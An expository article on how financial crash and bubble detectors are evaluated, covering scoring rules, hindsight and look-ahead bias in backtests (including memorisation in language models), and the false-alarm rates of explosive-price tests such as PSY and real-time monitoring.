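Some detectors give probabilities instead of alarms. The usual way to score them is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability $p$ and the outcome, which is 1 for a crash and 0 for no crash. Lower is better. If the true chance of a crash is 30%, the expected score is

$$0.3\,(1-p)^2 + 0.7\,p^2$$

This is 0.21 for a forecast of 30%, 0.30 for a forecast of 0% and 0.70 for a forecast of 100%. No other forecast does better than 30%. A score is called proper if forecasters can expect to do best by reporting what they believe.

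Some plausible scoring rules reward dishonest forecasts. If the score were the absolute difference between forecast and outcome, rather than the squared difference, with lower scores being better, a forecaster who believed a crash had a 30% chance would expect a score of 0.42 for forecasting 30% and 0.30 for forecasting 0%. Forecasters would learn to forecast 0% for rare crashes.

According to *Evaluating time-to-event forecasts under fixed-horizon right-censoring* (2026), a strictly proper scoring rule also gives a better expected score to the forecaster who knows more, if both forecasters make the best use of what they know. But an expected score is an average over many forecasts, and a few crashes may not be enough for the better-informed forecaster to score higher.

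For the detector with the 80% hit rate and 10% false positive rate, the calibrated crash probabilities are about 30% during alarms and 1% otherwise. Forecasting these gives an expected Brier score of 0.038, compared with 0.0475 for a constant 5% forecast. Relative to that constant forecast, each crash the detector catches improves its total score by about as much as five false alarms worsen it. Over 20 periods with a single crash, the ranking therefore depends largely on whether the detector happens to catch that crash.

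### The forecaster's dilemma

People rarely score forecasts for every period. They wait for a disaster and then look for someone who predicted it. Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015), in *Forecaster's Dilemma*, note that economists who had predicted the 2008 crisis gained a reputation for superior foresight. If only disasters count, forecasters do best by always predicting disaster, so a careful forecaster has to choose between being accurate and looking good.

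Lerch and colleagues demonstrated this with simulated data. Each outcome was the sum of a predictable part and random noise, and the noise caused two thirds of the variation. One forecaster knew the predictable part, and a second always forecast the long-run average. A third, the "extremist", knew the predictable part but added 2.5 to it every time. The table shows their average squared errors over all 10,000 outcomes and over the largest 5%.

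| Forecaster | All outcomes | Largest 5% only |
|---|---|---|
| Knows the predictable part | 0.67 | 2.12 |
| Always forecasts the average | 0.99 | 4.30 |
| Extremist | 6.96 | 1.61 |

The extremist forecaster, who adds a constant to the best possible forecast, does by far the worst overall but the best on extreme outcomes. Very large outcomes mostly occur when the noise is large and positive, so even the best possible forecast is too low in those cases, and the added constant makes up for it. The effect disappears when the predictable part of the outcome is large enough. Crashes are hard to predict, so the effect is likely to be strong for them.

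Denrell and Fang (2010), in *Predicting the Next Big Thing*, argue that correctly predicting an extreme event can be a sign of poor judgment. They found support for this in two laboratory experiments and in three years of professional forecasters' quarterly predictions of interest rates and inflation in the *Wall Street Journal*. Warwick Business School's *those experts heralded for beating the odds were just lucky* reports that the forecasters who had scored big wins against the consensus were the worst over the long term.

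Crash predictions are also harder to evaluate because crashes have no fixed date. *Time preference effects in forecasting* (2026) finds that evaluations of predictions about such events do not weight all possible outcomes equally. If someone predicts a crash before 2030, a crash next year would prove them right at once, but nobody could call them wrong until 2030.

The simplest remedy is to group cases by forecast instead of by whether a crash followed. Precision does this, unlike the hit rate (the share of crashes that were preceded by an alarm), because it measures how many of the alarms were followed by a crash.

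Another remedy is to use proper scores that emphasise extremes. Under one of these, the extremist in the simulation scored 0.575, far worse than the others. But there was little difference between the best forecaster, who scored 0.018, and the one who always forecast the average, who scored 0.019. Lerch and colleagues also found that tests using such scores were generally no better at telling forecasts apart than tests using ordinary proper scores.

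The choice of score can reverse results even in weather forecasting, which has far more data than finance. In *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?*, Biegert, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared three AI weather models with a traditional physics-based one on record-breaking heat, cold and wind in 2022. The physics-based model tended to win when they scored only the records that occurred, but the AI models generally won when the score also covered false alarms. The physics-based model predicted records more often, so it missed fewer but raised more false alarms. One of the scores that covered false alarms penalised them three times as heavily as comparable misses, so it was also biased, in favour of models that predict fewer records.

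### A crypto index that caught four out of four

All these problems appear in a recent index of stress in cryptocurrency markets. *ASRI* (Farzulla and Maksakov, 2026) combined four measures into an index from 0 to 100 and tested it on four crises: the collapse of the Terra/Luna currencies in May 2022, the failures of the lender Celsius and the fund Three Arrows Capital (3AC) a month later, the bankruptcy of the exchange FTX that November, and the run on Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) in March 2023.

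With a fixed threshold of 50, the index caught three of the four crises and missed Terra/Luna, which had the largest losses. Farzulla and Maksakov then ran a walk-forward test, a backtest that resets the threshold before each event. They set it at the level the index had exceeded on 10% of earlier days, excluding the 90 days before the crisis. All four crises counted as caught in this test because the index crossed the threshold at least once in the 30 days before each one.

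| Crisis | Threshold | Highest reading in the 30 days before | Share of all days under alarm | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terra/Luna | 37.2 | 46.0 | 58.7% | 11.1% |
| Celsius/3AC | 38.4 | 71.4 | 47.2% | 13.3% |
| FTX | 46.8 | 84.7 | 12.8% | 34.5% |
| SVB | 50.6 | 66.2 | 7.7% | 26.2% |

The last two columns apply each threshold to the whole history from 2021 to early 2026. Precision is the share of alarm days that fell within the 30 days before one of the crises. The thresholds for the first two crises would have kept the alarm on about half the time, with a precision of 11 to 13%. Since 6.5% of all days fell in those windows, an alarm day was only about twice as likely as an average day to fall in one. The thresholds for FTX and SVB were much more selective, partly because the data before those crises included the turmoil of 2022.

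Multiplying the four alarm shares suggests that a useless index had only a 0.3% chance of showing an alarm at all four moments. But the index had 30 days to cross the threshold each time. If alarms last about a month, a random 30-day window is about twice as likely to include an alarm as a random day, which raises the probability to nearly 4%. Almost all of the remaining evidence comes from FTX and SVB, because nearly any month would have counted as a hit at the first two thresholds. Even if we take all four hits at face value, the true hit rate could be as low as 40%.

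The daily results repeat Finley's problem. At the fixed threshold of 50, the index was right on 90.1% of 1,841 days, while an index that never raised an alarm would have been right on 93.5%. The area under the ROC curve is high, at 0.866, but the area under the curve of precision against hit rate is only 0.298. Treating the days as independent gives a 95% interval of 0.842 to 0.888 for the ROC area. Farzulla and Maksakov also resampled the data in 25-day blocks, because neighbouring days are alike, and got a wider interval of 0.756 to 0.949.

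The crypto index study usefully includes the comparison that Luen and Stark recommend. The VIX, a standard measure of expected volatility in American shares, had an ROC area of 0.875 by itself. The VIX is one of the inputs to the crypto index, so the other inputs did not measurably improve the index's ability to pick out these crises.

Another of their checks, a statistical test for unusually high readings around each crisis, went worse. Its nominal false positive rate was 5%, but it flagged 62% of 889 dates away from any crisis. Statisticians call this gap between nominal and actual rates a size distortion. The typical ordinary date also produced a stronger signal than any of the four crises. Farzulla and Maksakov therefore call the test inconclusive and do not claim to have a proven early-warning system.

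They are more generous about what counts as a false alarm. The index spent about six weeks in the alarm zone in July and August 2024, and the kind of crisis they were looking for did not follow. They describe 2024 and 2025 as free of "sustained false alarms" because world markets were under real stress at the time, but the rule they used to score the earlier years makes this episode a false alarm.

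They read the walk-forward result mainly as evidence against look-ahead bias, which makes results look better by using information that was not available at the time. That is fair for the thresholds, which they calculated from earlier data, but they chose the weights of the four components after seeing all four crises.

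## How does hindsight get into a backtest?

Many backtests, like that of the crypto index, exclude later data from some steps but not others. The prices may all come from before the forecast date, while the trend, the filters or the choice of dates depends on later data.

### Trends computed from later data

Many detectors measure how far a price or a debt level is above its trend, and the trend depends on which data go into it. A well-documented case is the credit-to-GDP gap, the amount by which private debt, as a share of national income, exceeds its trend. The Basel III banking rules use this gap as a guide to when banks should build up extra capital. The trend comes from the Hodrick–Prescott filter, which chooses the trend values $\mu_t$ that minimise

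$$\sum_{t}(c_t-\mu_t)^2+\lambda\sum_{t}\big[(\mu_{t+1}-\mu_t)-(\mu_t-\mu_{t-1})\big]^2$$

where $c_t$ is the credit ratio. The first sum penalises a trend that strays from the data, and the second penalises one that bends. A large $\lambda$, such as 400,000, gives a fairly straight trend. The filter minimises the total over all dates at once, so the trend for 2007 depends partly on what credit did in 2009. If credit falls after a boom, the later data pull the trend down, and the boom looks more obvious than it did at the time.

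Edge and Meisenzahl (2011), in *The unreliability of credit-to-GDP ratio gaps in real-time*, calculated the US credit-to-GDP gap for every quarter from 1980 to 2010 twice, first using only data up to that quarter and then using the whole series. With $\lambda$ at 400,000, the difference between the two estimates had a standard deviation of 4.7 percentage points, compared with 6.4 for the gap itself, and the estimates had opposite signs in 27% of quarters. The abstract of the journal version, *The Unreliability of Credit-to-GDP Ratio Gaps in Real Time* (2011), describes the revisions as "as large as the gap itself". That is true of several other trend methods but overstates the problem for this one.

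They also treated the highest 10% of readings as alarms and recalculated that threshold each quarter. The last column of the table shows how many real-time alarms were still alarms once the whole series was available.

| Trend method | Correlation of real-time and final gap | Opposite signs | Real-time alarms confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 0.97 | 11% | 39% |
| Hodrick–Prescott, λ = 400,000 | 0.73 | 27% | 40% |
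| Hodrick–Prescott, λ = 1,600 | 0.41 | 38% | 15% |
| Band-pass, cycles of 6 to 60 quarters | 0.41 | 32% | 0% |
| Cubic spline | −0.11 | 66% | 3% |

None of the 11 methods tested did better than 40%. Several would have signaled a need for extra bank capital between 2001 and 2003, although credit in those years does not look excessive in the full series. Edge and Meisenzahl estimate that a capital buffer of two percentage points at the end of 2001 could have cut bank lending by as much as $141 billion, just as the economy was coming out of a recession.

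These figures measure how often two versions of the gap disagree, not how often the gap is wrong about crises. An alarm that later data cancel may still have come before a crisis. *The credit-to-GDP gap and countercyclical capital buffers*, a BIS reply to such criticism, maintains that the gap has been a robust single indicator across many countries and crises. The critics and the BIS can both be right, because the Basel Committee's consultation document calculated the gap using only data up to each date. A backtest that uses the whole-sample version can't be defended this way, since nobody could have run that detector at the time.

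### Data that nobody had yet

Even if a backtest fits the trend only to quarters before the test date, it may use figures published after that date. US statisticians publish their first estimate of GDP one month after the quarter ends and revise it in each of the next two months. The credit figures take about two and a half months. A backtest that uses the December credit-to-GDP ratio on 31 December therefore uses a figure that nobody could have had until more than two months later. Annual revisions can later change much of the series.

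Edge and Meisenzahl collected 63 archived versions of the credit ratio, one for each quarter from 1995 to 2010, to find out how much revisions matter. The revisions had little effect, and nearly all of the change in the gap came from the trend. So for this indicator, today's data cut off at the right date are a good substitute for the data people had at the time. That may not be true of other indicators, and researchers can check only if somebody kept the old versions.

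Detectors that use only share prices have an advantage, because share prices are rarely revised. But a backtest can still use index values from before the index existed. *Detection of Chinese Stock Market Bubbles with LPPLS Confidence Indicator* (Shu and Zhu, 2019) tested a log-periodic detector on the CSI 300, an index of large Chinese shares. Its data start in January 2002 and its first reading is for 1 March 2005, but the index has existed only since 8 April 2005. Someone must have calculated the earlier values afterwards, so nobody could have taken the March reading at the time.

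### Windows that stop just before the peak

An LPPLS fit uses prices from a chosen window, and a researcher who knows when the bubble burst can use that date to decide where the window ends. In what they call a post-mortem of the 2007 Chinese bubble, Shu and Zhu pooled 220 fits whose windows ended between 23 August and 11 October 2007. The middle 60% of the predicted end dates ran from 21 September to 22 October, which looks like an excellent forecast because the market peaked on 16 October. For the 2015 bubble they used 48 fits whose windows ended between 22 April and 11 June, the day before the peak, and the peak again fell within the predicted range.

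The method's rules make this result easy to get. A fit is valid only if the predicted end comes after the window ends, by no more than a fifth of the window's length. The windows were 50 to 750 trading days long, so this limit ranged from 10 to 150 trading days. If every window stops in the eight weeks before a peak, many of the predictions will fall near the peak.

Nobody knew at the time that 11 October was a good day to stop. Shu and Zhu's detector was already finding bubble patterns in January 2007, and any valid fit from that month could put the end of the bubble no later than about mid-September, a month too early. Someone who followed those first forecasts would have seen the predicted dates pass while the market kept rising.

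### Filters tuned on the test cases

Shu and Zhu's main result does not depend on hand-picked windows. They calculated a "confidence indicator" every five trading days until April 2018, 638 times in all. Each time, they fitted the model to 141 windows ending on that date, and the indicator was the share of fits that passed a set of filters. The calculation uses only prices up to that date, so in that respect it is a proper walk-forward test.

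The filters set limits on, among other things, how sharply growth accelerates and how fast the price oscillates. Shu and Zhu write that these conditions come from studies of earlier bubbles, and they cite two studies, one of the Chinese bubbles of 2005–2007 and 2008–2009 and one of the Shanghai bubble of 2015. The indicator then detects these same three bubbles.

Detecting the same three bubbles again is closer to an in-sample fit than to a test, even though every reading used only past prices. Using a different index of the same stock market does not add new bubbles. The filters may still be good, since researchers have to learn what a bubble looks like from some examples.

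### Alarms matched to famous events

Shu and Zhu infer that their indicator has "an outstanding performance" from the fact that the periods they detected correspond to well-known events. Reasoning this way means starting from the events everyone remembers and looking for a signal near each one. It doesn't establish how often signals appear at other times or how strong a signal must be to count.

The indicator, which can range from 0 to 1, peaked at 0.27 in 2007, 0.10 in 2009 and 0.118 in 2015. An alarm threshold of 0.10 would have caught all three bubbles, while a threshold of 0.12 would have caught only the first. Shu and Zhu set no threshold, so nobody can count the indicator's false alarms.

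The outcome is just as flexible. In the LPPLS model, a bubble may end in a crash, a sideways market or slower growth. Shu and Zhu count the signals of November 2014 to January 2015 as correct because the pattern changed in January, although the market did not peak until June. After the 2009 signals, the index fell by just over 25% in August, well short of a 40% crash. Signals in late 2016 and September 2017 matched no famous event, and Shu and Zhu treat them as signs that a bubble might be emerging. With scoring like this, it is hard to see what would count as a failed alarm. Matching signals to events also cannot show how often the model finds bubbles in prices that contain none.

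### What a walk-forward test leaves in place

A walk-forward test recalculates everything at each date, which removes whole-sample trends and thresholds. If the tester uses archived data, the test also removes later revisions. If all the readings are published, the tester cannot stop the window just before a known peak, because the same rule produces a reading on every date.

Researchers remember 2000 and 2008 when they design a backtest. Anyone who designed a detector after 2008 knew that American house prices and household debt had soared before the crisis. That knowledge affects which variable they watch, which markets they include, how long the windows are and what counts as a crash, all before the test begins. The Basel Committee considered four values of $\lambda$ in 2010, two years after the worst crisis in the modern American data. Excluding the data after 2006 from a test does not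 remove the researcher's reason for thinking that credit matters.

Correcting for the number of variants tried does not account for ideas that researchers rejected without testing them. Only a prospective test can rule out the influence of hindsight on those rejections.

### Pretrained models

Language models can bring hindsight into a backtest because their parameters retain some of the text they were trained on, which runs up to a cutoff date. Even if a researcher gives a model an article from 1999 and nothing later, its answer may reflect what people wrote about the crash of 2000. Older programs didn't have this problem because they had only the data that researchers gave them. Grotteria and Othen's press index relies on language models, so it is exposed to this risk.

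Gao, Jiang and Yan (2025), in *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts*, measured how much a model recalls. They gave Llama-3.3-70B, a Meta model with training data up to December 2023, only a company's name, its ticker symbol and a date, and asked whether the share price had gone up or down that day. The model could also answer "unknown". Their recall score is the combined probability that the model assigns to "up" and "down". For Kodak on 29 July 2020, when the shares soared on news of a government loan, the model assigned about 99.99% probability to "up", although the prompt contained no news.

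The average score for share prices peaked at 0.88 in 2020 and fell to almost zero in 2024, after the cutoff. In a similar test on companies' investment spending, scores were much lower but also peaked in 2020, with a second peak in 2008. This is a problem for testing crash detectors, because the model seems to have memorized the most about the turbulent years that the test needs.

Recall distorts a backtest only if it affects the forecasts. To check this, Gao and colleagues had the model judge whether each of 91,357 headlines from 2012 to 2023 was good or bad for the company's share price, and estimated

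$$r = \beta_1 s + \beta_2 L + \beta_3\,(s \times L) + \varepsilon$$

where $r$ is the next day's return, $s$ is the model's forecast and $L$ is its recall score. A positive $\beta_3$ means that forecasts work better where the model recalls more. It was positive, and an increase of one standard deviation in recall made the forecast about a third more powerful. For investment spending, the increase was about 12%.

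The effect disappeared after the cutoff, which Gao and colleagues count as confirmation. But every recall score in 2024 was below 0.0001, so the scores varied too little for a regression to detect the effect even if it existed.

### How much does it inflate results?

One way to measure the inflation is to compare models that differ only in their cutoff dates. In *DatedGPT*, Yan, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained twelve small language models from scratch, with yearly cutoffs from 2013 to 2024, and tested them on 61,290 headlines. In the clean version, they tested each headline on a model whose training data ended the year before the headline. They used the 2024 model for every headline in the contaminated version.

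They then simulated buying shares with good news and betting against those with bad news. The Sharpe ratio, which measures return relative to risk, was already good in the clean version, at 3.20, and look-ahead bias raised it to 3.65 in the contaminated one. It also rose from 3.37 to 3.52 in a second family of dated models, but a third family showed no consistent gain.

Their paper also gives a "lookahead premium" of 26.4 basis points, or 0.264 percentage points. This measures how strongly next-day returns followed the part of the contaminated model's answers that differed from the clean model's, not how much contamination raised returns. The strength of the whole signal rose much less, from 28.3 to 33.0 basis points.

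Li, Wang and Ma (2026) found larger effects. In *Summoning the Oracle to Slay It*, they developed a way to suppress memorised outcomes while a model produces its answer. They tested it on five models and five very large companies, and it reduced the most affected model's average backtest return by 67.1%. Returns in 2025 changed little for the three larger models.

In *Look-Ahead-Bench*, Benhenda (2026) had language models manage a portfolio of five big technology shares, first from April to September 2021 and then from July to December 2024. The standard models' training data covered the 2021 period. The training data for the Pitinf models, a commercial family, ends in January 2020, so both periods were new to them. Holding the shares throughout earned about 25% in each period, and the table shows how many percentage points above or below that each strategy returned.

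| Strategy | 2021 | 2024 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | +13.8 | −3.4 | −17.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | +19.3 | +4.0 | −15.3 |
| DeepSeek 3.2 | +20.7 | −1.0 | −21.8 |
| Pitinf-Large | +6.0 | +7.3 | +1.3 |
| Buying recent winners | +8.0 | +5.8 | −2.2 |
| Random trades | −13.9 | −24.2 | −10.3 |

The standard models lost most of their advantage, as one would expect if they had been relying on memory. But random trades, which cannot benefit from memory, also did 10 points worse in the second period. With only five similar shares and two half-years, a drop of 15 to 22 points is suggestive at most. DeepSeek's training data also run to July 2024, so they cover part of the second period.

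### When the future makes forecasts worse

Time-series foundation models are trained on large collections of numbers, such as prices or rainfall, and then forecast series they have not been fitted to. *Rethinking Evaluation in the Era of Time Series Foundation Models* (2025) traced the data behind 22 of these models and found that data used to train one model were sometimes used to test another. It also warns that leakage can be indirect. For example, a model that was never trained on Spanish share prices may have learned about March 2020 from French ones.

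In *Does Training on Future Data Pay?*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested whether such leakage makes forecasts of stock market returns look more accurate than they are. They used five sets of time-series models, each with a separate version for every yearly cutoff, to forecast returns in 14 national markets over one to twelve months. For each forecast date, they compared the version trained on data up to the previous year with versions trained on data extending past that date.

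Among the models trained on American shares, those with future data did worse in 18 of 20 comparisons for the US market. One more year of data from before the forecast date reduced the forecast error slightly, but the first year that extended past that date increased it by 5.65% of the error of a simple historical average, so age alone does not explain the result. Models trained on shares from around the world gave more mixed results, and future data typically improved their US market forecasts slightly.

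A likely reason is that these models learn general patterns from the daily returns of individual companies rather than simply looking up the monthly market return. Patterns from later years may fit earlier years badly. Chen and colleagues conclude that using future data breaks the rules of a backtest but does not prove that the result is inflated.

Tests on rain gauge data gave broadly similar evidence. Yang, Sehgal and Bayati (2026), in *How much does pretraining contamination help time series foundation models?*, compared forecasts for gauges in the training data of Chronos, a model family from Amazon, with forecasts for similar gauges that were not. After adjusting for how hard each gauge was to forecast, they estimated that being in the training data gave an advantage of at most about 6%. They also planted copies of particular series in the training data of several models. Most models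 forecast a copied series noticeably better only after 8 to 80 exposures, but they estimated that the original Chronos training had included each day of rain about once.

Unlike a day of rain, the stock market crash of autumn 2008 appears in thousands of related price series, so a model may have had far more than 80 chances to learn its shape. The studies of share returns and rainfall also average over long periods. A model could gain nothing on average and still have an unfair advantage in the few months on which a crash detector is judged.

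### Hidden names and fixed cutoffs

Hiding the names and dates in a text is a poor way to keep hindsight out of a backtest. Models can often recognise a company from context, and Gao and colleagues argue that masking leaves subtler kinds of recall intact. Masking can also remove information that a forecaster legitimately needs. *MemGuard-Alpha* (2026) describes research in which losing that information did more damage than the bias from hindsight. Masking works even less well for bubbles, because an article's subject, such as internet start-ups or subprime mortgages, reveals its date.

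Using a model with a fixed training cutoff is much better, because the model cannot have learned from later events. *Large Language Models* (2024), a framework for economists, also says researchers can manage leakage by choosing the right model and research design. A fixed cutoff may reduce accuracy only slightly. Researchers cited in *MemGuard-Alpha* compared fixed-cutoff models with a much larger conventional one, found similar Sharpe ratios, and concluded that the bias was modest for news-based return forecasts.

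Models with a cutoff early enough for a clean test on past crashes are hard to find. The earliest of the twelve DatedGPT models has data up to 2013, so none of them can give a clean forecast of 2000 or 2008. Some of the time-series models that Chen and colleagues used have cutoffs as early as 2000, which makes a clean test on 2008 possible. But as they point out, the design of these models did not exist at the time. The alternative is to test a recent model only on events after its cutoff, but that period may not contain a crash.

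### A 34% return, audited

In *Identifying and Quantifying Financial Bubbles with the Hyped Log-Periodic Power Law Model* (2025), Cao, Shao and colleagues added measures of media attention and news sentiment to a log-periodic curve and trained a neural network on the result. Their abstract reports an average annualised return of 34.13% in a backtest on US shares from 2018 to 2024.

The network learned what a bubble is from labels that the researchers made with their own formula. When the price is above the fitted curve, the formula is

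$$\text{Bubble Score} = \epsilon + \alpha_1 H + \alpha_2 S$$

where $\epsilon$ is the distance between the price and the curve, scaled to lie between −1 and 1, $H$ is the share's portion of media coverage and $S$ is the tone of the news. A score that stays above 0.8 for at least ten trading days counts as a bubble. This is an odd choice, because in the log-periodic model the curve itself describes the bubble. A price that followed the curve perfectly would have an $\epsilon$ of zero and might not count as a bubble at all.

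The network's forecasts for the next five days had an average correlation of 0.625 with this score. The network can therefore predict the score to some extent, but the score is calculated from prices and news that also go into the network. The correlation does not show whether the shares were overpriced or later crashed. Cao and colleagues also write that their method keeps false positives low, but nobody can check this without an independent list of bubbles or crashes.

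The dates in the abstract are misleading too. The data cover 2018 to 2024, but the trades behind the 34% ran only from November 2023 to December 2024 and covered only a group of real-estate shares. Keeping the last part of the data for testing is good practice, but the largest fall in the S&P 500 in those 14 months was 8.49%, so the test contains no market crash. Using all seven years would not have added a crash by the 40% definition, since the falls of 2020 and 2022 were both smaller than that.

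Some individual shares did crash. Anywhere Real Estate, an American property broker, fell 62% from its high. Using forecasts five days ahead, the strategy roughly doubled its money on the share in three trades. With forecasts three days ahead, it made two trades and gained about half as much. Cao and colleagues ran all five forecast horizons for each share and identified the best one afterwards. Their conclusion quotes the best figure for this company.

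Their main comparison is with their own simpler strategy, which trades directly on the Bubble Score and earned 16.64% a year. That figure covers 32 shares, while the percentages published for the network are consistent with a group of 24, so the two averages may cover different companies. Although the test was labelled real estate, the simpler strategy's best result came from Aemetis, a renewable fuel producer.

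An investor would also want to know what the market earned. The table for Anywhere Real Estate lists the S&P 500's annualised return as 27.22%, but the text beside it gives "around 11–13%" for both the index and holding the share. A few very good results raised the 34.13% average. The median share in the test returned 21.49%, less than the 27.22% listed for the index.

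## How often do tests for explosive prices raise false alarms?

Tests for explosive prices are designed to have a set false positive rate, usually 5%. Researchers can check this rate without a history of crashes by simulating thousands of price series that contain no bubble and counting the alarms. These simulations show that the actual rate matches the intended one only under conditions that real markets often don't meet.

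### How the PSY test works

The PSY test uses a regression to find out whether a price grows faster the higher it gets:

$$\Delta y_t = \alpha + \beta\,y_{t-1} + \sum_{k=1}^{K}\gamma_k\,\Delta y_{t-k} + u_t$$

Here $y$ is usually the logarithm of the price or of the price–dividend ratio, and the $\gamma$ terms account for recent changes. If $\beta$ is zero, the price is a random walk, and its level does not help predict its next move. If $\beta$ is negative, the price tends to return to an average. If $\beta$ is positive, growth is explosive. The tester divides the estimate of $\beta$ by its standard error and counts only high values as evidence of explosive growth, which makes the test right-tailed.

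A boom may fill only a few years of a long series, so a single regression could miss it. For each end date, the tester therefore runs the regression from every start date that leaves a minimum number of observations, and keeps the highest result. *Technology Fundamentals and False Bubble Detection* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applied the test to the inflation-adjusted Nasdaq index from 1975 to 2005. The search covered about 56,000 windows, based on 372 months of data and a minimum window of 38 months.

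The highest of so many results will be large even if there is no bubble. To find out how large, the tester simulates random walks of the same length, runs the same search on each, and records the highest result. The critical value is the one that only 5% of these highest results exceed. For the Nasdaq, 2,000 simulations gave a critical value of 2.175. The actual result was 2.199, so the test only just detected explosive growth.

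The tester dates a bubble by comparing the highest result for each end date with that date's critical value. The bubble starts when the result rises above the critical value and ends when it falls back below. This method gave two episodes, one in May 1996 and one from November 1999 to March 2000.

The length of the series also affects the test's result. When Chen and colleagues extended the data to 2025, the highest test statistic was still 2.199, but the 5% critical value rose to 2.239 because a longer search is more likely to find a high value by chance. The dot-com bubble was then significant only at the 10% level, and the test no longer detected the May 1996 episode, although the prices from the 1990s had not changed.

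### What the 5% covers

These tests are designed to have a 5% chance of raising an alarm when the price is a random walk with steady volatility and the tester runs the whole test once. That rate is for each series, not for each month or two-year period. The share of alarms that are false is a different figure, which depends on how common bubbles are.

An alarm is evidence that a price is not following a random walk, but a bubble is only one possible cause. Central banks also run these tests repeatedly, as the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas does with house prices around the world.

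### Testing again every month

Suppose a central bank tests a market every month, with a 5% chance of a false alarm each time. If the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm within a year would be 46%. Consecutive tests share most of their data, so the true figure is lower, but it can't be calculated from the 5% alone. Astill, Harvey and colleagues (2018), in *Real-Time Monitoring for Explosive Financial Bubbles*, warn that reusing a critical value meant for a single test gives an unknown false positive rate that is probably far above the stated rate and keeps growing as monitoring continues.

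Their remedy uses a simpler statistic, calculated from the last $m$ monthly price changes:

$$S=\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{m} i\,\Delta y_i}{\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{m}(i\,\Delta y_i)^2}}$$

The most recent change gets the largest weight, so the statistic is high when a price has been rising faster and faster. The tester calculates it for every month of a training period assumed to contain no bubble, and notes the highest value. Monitoring then starts, and an alarm goes off as soon as a new value exceeds that maximum.

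The false positive rate follows from a simple argument. If nothing about the market has changed, the highest value of all is equally likely to fall in any month. The chance that it falls in the monitoring period is therefore

$$\text{false positive rate} \approx \frac{M}{N+M}$$

where $N$ is the number of values from the training period and $M$ the number from monitoring. With 240 training values, or about 20 years of data, the rate is 4.8% after one year of monitoring and 20% after five.

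A tester can also use the formula to work out when to stop monitoring. Twenty quiet years of training data allow just over 12 months of monitoring at a false positive rate of 5%, or 26 months at 10%. Adding the uneventful months to the training period doesn't help, because the highest training value, which a new value must exceed to raise an alarm, stays the same. The remedy makes the false positive rate known, but it can't keep the rate low for decades.

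Astill and colleagues monitored five national share indices from January 1995, using training data from 1973. They used three window lengths and two alarm rules, one based on the highest value and the other on the longest run of high values. Of the 30 combinations of index, window and rule, 16 raised an alarm by January 2002. The earliest alarm was for the S&P 500 in May 1995, when the false positive rate had reached only 2.3%. The alarm for Japan's Nikkei came in April 2000, when the rate was 22.8%.

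These rates apply to a single combination of rule, window and index. The false alarm rate is higher when using the earliest alarm from any of the 30 combinations. Astill and colleagues also chose this period because earlier tests had found explosive prices in it, so the exercise is a backtest.

The May 1995 alarm came almost five years before the dot-com peak, so it was false as a warning of a 40% fall within two years.

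### Faster alarms

*Real-time monitoring procedures for early detection of bubbles* (Whitehouse, Harvey and Leybourne, 2025) sets out to fix a weakness in the statistic that Astill and colleagues use. Price changes appear in both the numerator and the denominator, so a bubble raises both. The statistic can never exceed the square root of the window length, which is about 3.2 for a window of ten months. If the highest value in the training period is already close to that limit, even a strong bubble may take a long time to exceed it.

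Whitehouse and colleagues remove the explosive growth from the denominator. They fit either a trend or a regression on the previous price level to the changes in the window, then use only the unexplained part. They do the same for the training period, so in large samples the false positive rate still follows the formula above. In simulations, the new versions often detected bubbles much earlier.

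They applied these versions to the ratio of house prices to rents in 17 countries and found that the versions could have raised an alarm for the United States in the first quarter of 1999. American house prices peaked almost eight years later, at the end of 2006, after rising by 64% since early 1995. They then fell by 13% in less than two years.

No crash followed within two years of the alarm, and even the fall of 2006 to 2008 was far less than 40%. A regulator who wants to tighten lending rules might still welcome eight years' notice. Whitehouse and colleagues do not claim to forecast crashes, and their model includes the start of a bubble but not its end.

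In simulations by Astill and colleagues, if a bubble burst before the test had detected it, an alarm afterwards was very unlikely, because the crash dominated the test statistic until the window moved past it. Shorter windows detected bubbles sooner, but longer windows had detected more of them by the time they ended.

### When volatility changes

The usual critical values come from simulated random walks with steady volatility, but real markets go through calm and turbulent periods. When a random walk becomes more volatile, it can make a long upward run much larger than any earlier movement, which can look like accelerating growth in a regression. Four of the five researchers behind the Astill study found in earlier work that PWY, the original version of the PSY test, can raise far too many false alarms when volatility changes.

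The monitoring method raises few extra false alarms when volatility rises, because it divides recent price changes by their own size. When Astill and colleagues tripled the volatility of simulated prices just as monitoring began, its false positive rate hardly changed. A rival method that adds up price changes since the end of the training period raised many more false alarms.

Sarkar and Wells (2026), in *Is There an AI Bubble?*, keep the regression of the PWY test, which always starts at the beginning of the series, but recalibrate the alarm thresholds using simulated prices with persistent changes in volatility. They also argue that the start and end of a bubble need different thresholds. Before a bubble the price is a random walk, so the tester should flag a start when the statistic is too high for a random walk. Once a bubble is under way, the tester should flag its end when the statistic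 becomes too low for an explosive price.

Sarkar and Wells set their start threshold at the level that 10% of simulated random walks exceed, which is roughly $\log(n)/10$ for a series of $n$ days. They set their end threshold at the level that 10% of simulated bubbles fall below, averaged over many kinds of bubble, which is roughly $\log(n)/2$. After 1,000 trading days these are 0.69 and 3.45, while the PWY test uses about 0.02 for both. A statistic of 2 is then above their start threshold and below their end threshold, so it can count towards either a start or an end. Sarkar and Wells also require the statistic to stay above the start threshold for two months before they count a start, and below the end threshold for one month before they count an end.

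Sarkar and Wells compared the two tests on 12 large technology and semiconductor companies. For 2018 to 2020, the PWY test found explosive prices in 10 of the 11 companies with enough data, and the new test found them only in Tesla. For 2022 to 2026, the PWY test found them in 11 of the 12 companies and the new test in 6. Sarkar and Wells consider the PWY results implausible. They may be right, but without knowing which companies really had bubbles, we can't assume that the new test is more accurate because it finds fewer.

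In their simulations, the new thresholds seemed to help at least as much when volatility was steady, which raises doubts about whether better handling of volatility explains the improvement. With steady volatility, the new test detected the start of 81 to 83% of simulated bubbles, compared with 73 to 76% for the PWY test. The gap was no wider with persistent changes in volatility, when the new test detected 66 to 80% and the PWY test 62 to 74%.

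Two problems remain. The theory assumes that average volatility, measured from the start of the series, soon settles close to its final level, which rules out a large and lasting jump halfway through. Also, the start threshold gives a 10% false positive rate for a single test, but Sarkar and Wells apply it every day for years. The two-month rule must reduce false alarms, but 10% cannot be taken as the rate for the whole period.

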